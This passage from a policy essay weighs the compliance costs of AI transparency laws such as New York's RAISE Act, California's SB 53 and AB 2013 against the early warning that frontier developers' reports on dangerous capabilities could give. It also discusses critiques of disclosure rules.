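Rinehart, who is much more worried about these costs, asked chatbots to estimate the hours a company would need to comply with the RAISE Act as it stood in June 2025. Rinehart had already used this method in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) on a rule the US Commerce Department proposed under President Biden's executive order. The rule would have required quarterly reports from companies that trained very large models or owned very large clusters. Industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, said the department's own estimate was far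 too low. Peko Wan, who runs a cryptocurrency payments company, put the cost at over half a million dollars a year.

| Who made the estimate | Rule | Estimated burden |
|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | A 2023 draft of the EU AI Act | €0.8 million to €1.4 million per model |
| Chatbots, asked by Rinehart | RAISE Act, June 2025 version | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, then 280 to 1,600 a year |
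| US Commerce Department | Proposed reporting rule | 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies |
| Chatbots, asked by Rinehart | Proposed reporting rule | 280 to 1,140 hours in the first year |
| Peko Wan | Proposed reporting rule | $570,000 to $815,500 a year |

None of these figures is reliable. Rinehart calls the estimates in his own article "heroic", and no company had yet complied with any of the rules. But people with opposite views of regulation estimated costs that a frontier developer could easily afford. At $100 an hour, about what a California study allowed for lawyers, 2,810 hours would cost $281,000. That is less than 0.06% of $500 million, the revenue above which most of the American duties apply. A company investing €2 billion in a model would have little reason to make it weaker to save €1.4 million.

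Even €0.8 million could be prohibitive for a small developer, which is a good argument for exemptions. But some figures in the debate concern other laws. Jordan Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, says California's rules will cost small businesses nearly $16,000 a year each, and wants Congress to override state AI laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. His figure covers privacy and cybersecurity rules, and his example is a coffee shop owner who uses AI. *SB 53 FAQs*, which defends California's frontier AI law, replies that SB 53 places no new regulations on small developers.

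Supporters of pre-emption have a stronger argument about conflicting laws. Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* argues that companies must either follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or release different products in different states. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* approved of SB 53's limited scope but warned that other states were choosing different thresholds. New York's bill at the time, for example, also covered some models that cost only $5 million to build. The California, New York and Illinois laws now share a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so conflicting laws are a smaller problem for frontier developers than before.

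Estimates of staff time don't include the harm to developers from revealing secrets. xAI complains that AB 2013 gives competitors a "roadmap" to how it trains its models. Legislators can reduce this harm by having developers send sensitive details to a regulator in confidence, though the public then learns less.

The cost of paperwork may also fall. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), who place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulation, expect AI to run safety tests, compile transparency reports and watch for incidents. They distinguish administrative costs, such as paperwork, from the cost of redesigning a product. Quality rules for nuclear plants, for instance, add an estimated 23% to the cost of concrete and 41% to the cost of steel. A disclosure duty mainly creates administrative work, which is easier to automate.

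O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that lawmakers could delay a law's effect until AI can do most of the compliance work for less than a set cost. This could suit duties on small developers. The largest companies can already afford to report, so waiting would delay useful information and save them very little.

### How large developers' reports warn about everyone else

The strongest reply to the sceptic accepts that some developers will never report. It relies on the order in which developers acquire new capabilities. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model this as

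p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Here *i* is the money a developer spends on compute, f_h converts that money into operations, and f_a converts those operations into the model's performance, *p*. Both functions rise over time because hardware gets cheaper and training methods improve.

This lets small developers reach a given level of performance for less money, and lets large developers get more performance from the same budget. Suppose a certain level of performance lets a model find and exploit serious software flaws. The biggest spender reaches it first, then companies with moderate budgets, and eventually individuals. By the time an individual can afford to train such a model, the biggest spender has had one for years and has built better ones.

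One argument for these laws is that the developers who spend the most are few, and governments can identify them. If the law makes them test for dangerous abilities and report the results, officials learn what is possible before most people can do it. Officials can use that time to get software fixed, screen orders for synthetic DNA or restrict laboratory equipment, without having to find the individuals who will have the same ability later.

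A government could ask companies to share this information voluntarily, but companies have become more secretive. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and training methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Companies can also weaken their voluntary safety promises. AI News reports that OpenAI has said it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group that supported SB 53, argues that a law can hold companies to promises they have already made.

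### How much warning this gives

Pilz and colleagues give figures that suggest how far people who train from scratch lag behind large developers, though they don't measure the lag itself. Training an image classifier to a set accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. If language models became cheaper to train at the same rate, one that cost $100 million would cost $100,000 about five years later.

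By Epoch AI's figures, open-weight models shorten those five years to about four months overall, and six to seven months for cyber capabilities. If a company reported a new hacking ability on the day it released a closed model, defenders might have half a year before anyone could download a model that matched it. If the company reported the ability at the start of three months of internal use, defenders would have about nine months. This warning seems well worth the cost of roughly €1 million per model.

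The warning can fail in several ways:

- **The leading developer publishes its weights.** Everyone then gets the capability at once. A thief who steals a closed model's weights also has it immediately.
- **A small model gets there first.** Pilz and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. That is a millionth of the American threshold. Similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon, and their developers would have no duty to report.
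- **The developer doesn't notice.** Without rigorous testing, a dangerous ability may come to light only after many people have access to the model.
- **Defenders can't use the time.** Even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. Governments could still restrict the materials needed to make it, as Rinehart would prefer.

In most of these cases, better enforcement against individuals would not restore the warning. A government would need to test small specialised models itself, improve companies' security and discourage them from publishing the weights of particularly dangerous models.

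### Does disclosure change anything among those who comply?

Shen and colleagues question whether disclosure achieves much even when developers obey. They studied rules on training data and identified three fallacies in them.

Lawmakers often ask for information that can't serve their purpose. AB 2013, for example, requires a developer to state whether its training data includes personal information or copyrighted work. A novelist can't learn from that statement whether a company trained on her book. She would need to be able to look it up in the data, and no current law gives her that ability. Legislators weakened the bill's requirement from "a description" of the data to "a high-level summary" after objections about trade secrets and feasibility.

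Transparency laws also rely on someone checking developers' answers. Shen and colleagues compare AI disclosures with American food labels, which inspired many of the proposals. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of sampled products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet regulators gave up on random checks. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the likely penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. An honest answer could help copyright owners sue, so a developer may find it cheaper to break the disclosure law.

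Finally, lawmakers expect people to act on what companies disclose. Few consumers can interpret a list of thousands of data sources, and they can't switch to a better-behaved company if every company trains on most of the internet. Disclosure can even backfire. After the United States required food makers to label sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting.

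Shen and colleagues want to repair these laws rather than abandon them. They recommend one clear purpose for each disclosure, a standard format, and an agency with enough staff and proportionate penalties. They also want lawmakers to design disclosures for journalists, researchers and charities, who can explain them to everyone else.

These criticisms apply less strongly to reports on dangerous capabilities. A few officials can read a warning about hacking and alert software companies, so it doesn't depend on millions of consumers changing their behaviour. Such a warning is also easier to check than a disclosure about training data, because an evaluator can rerun a hacking test on a released model but usually can't reconstruct the data it was trained on.

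Transparency laws can still require the wrong information. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, points out that the law sets no minimum level of safety. ARI says a company could lawfully declare that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks, or drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. This weakens Billen's claim that the law holds companies to their promises. A declaration that a company does essentially nothing would still alert a government to a careless developer, but it would reveal nothing about what the developer's model can do. To get a useful warning, legislators would have to specify which abilities developers must test for and require the results before release. They would also have to pay for enough experts to read the results.
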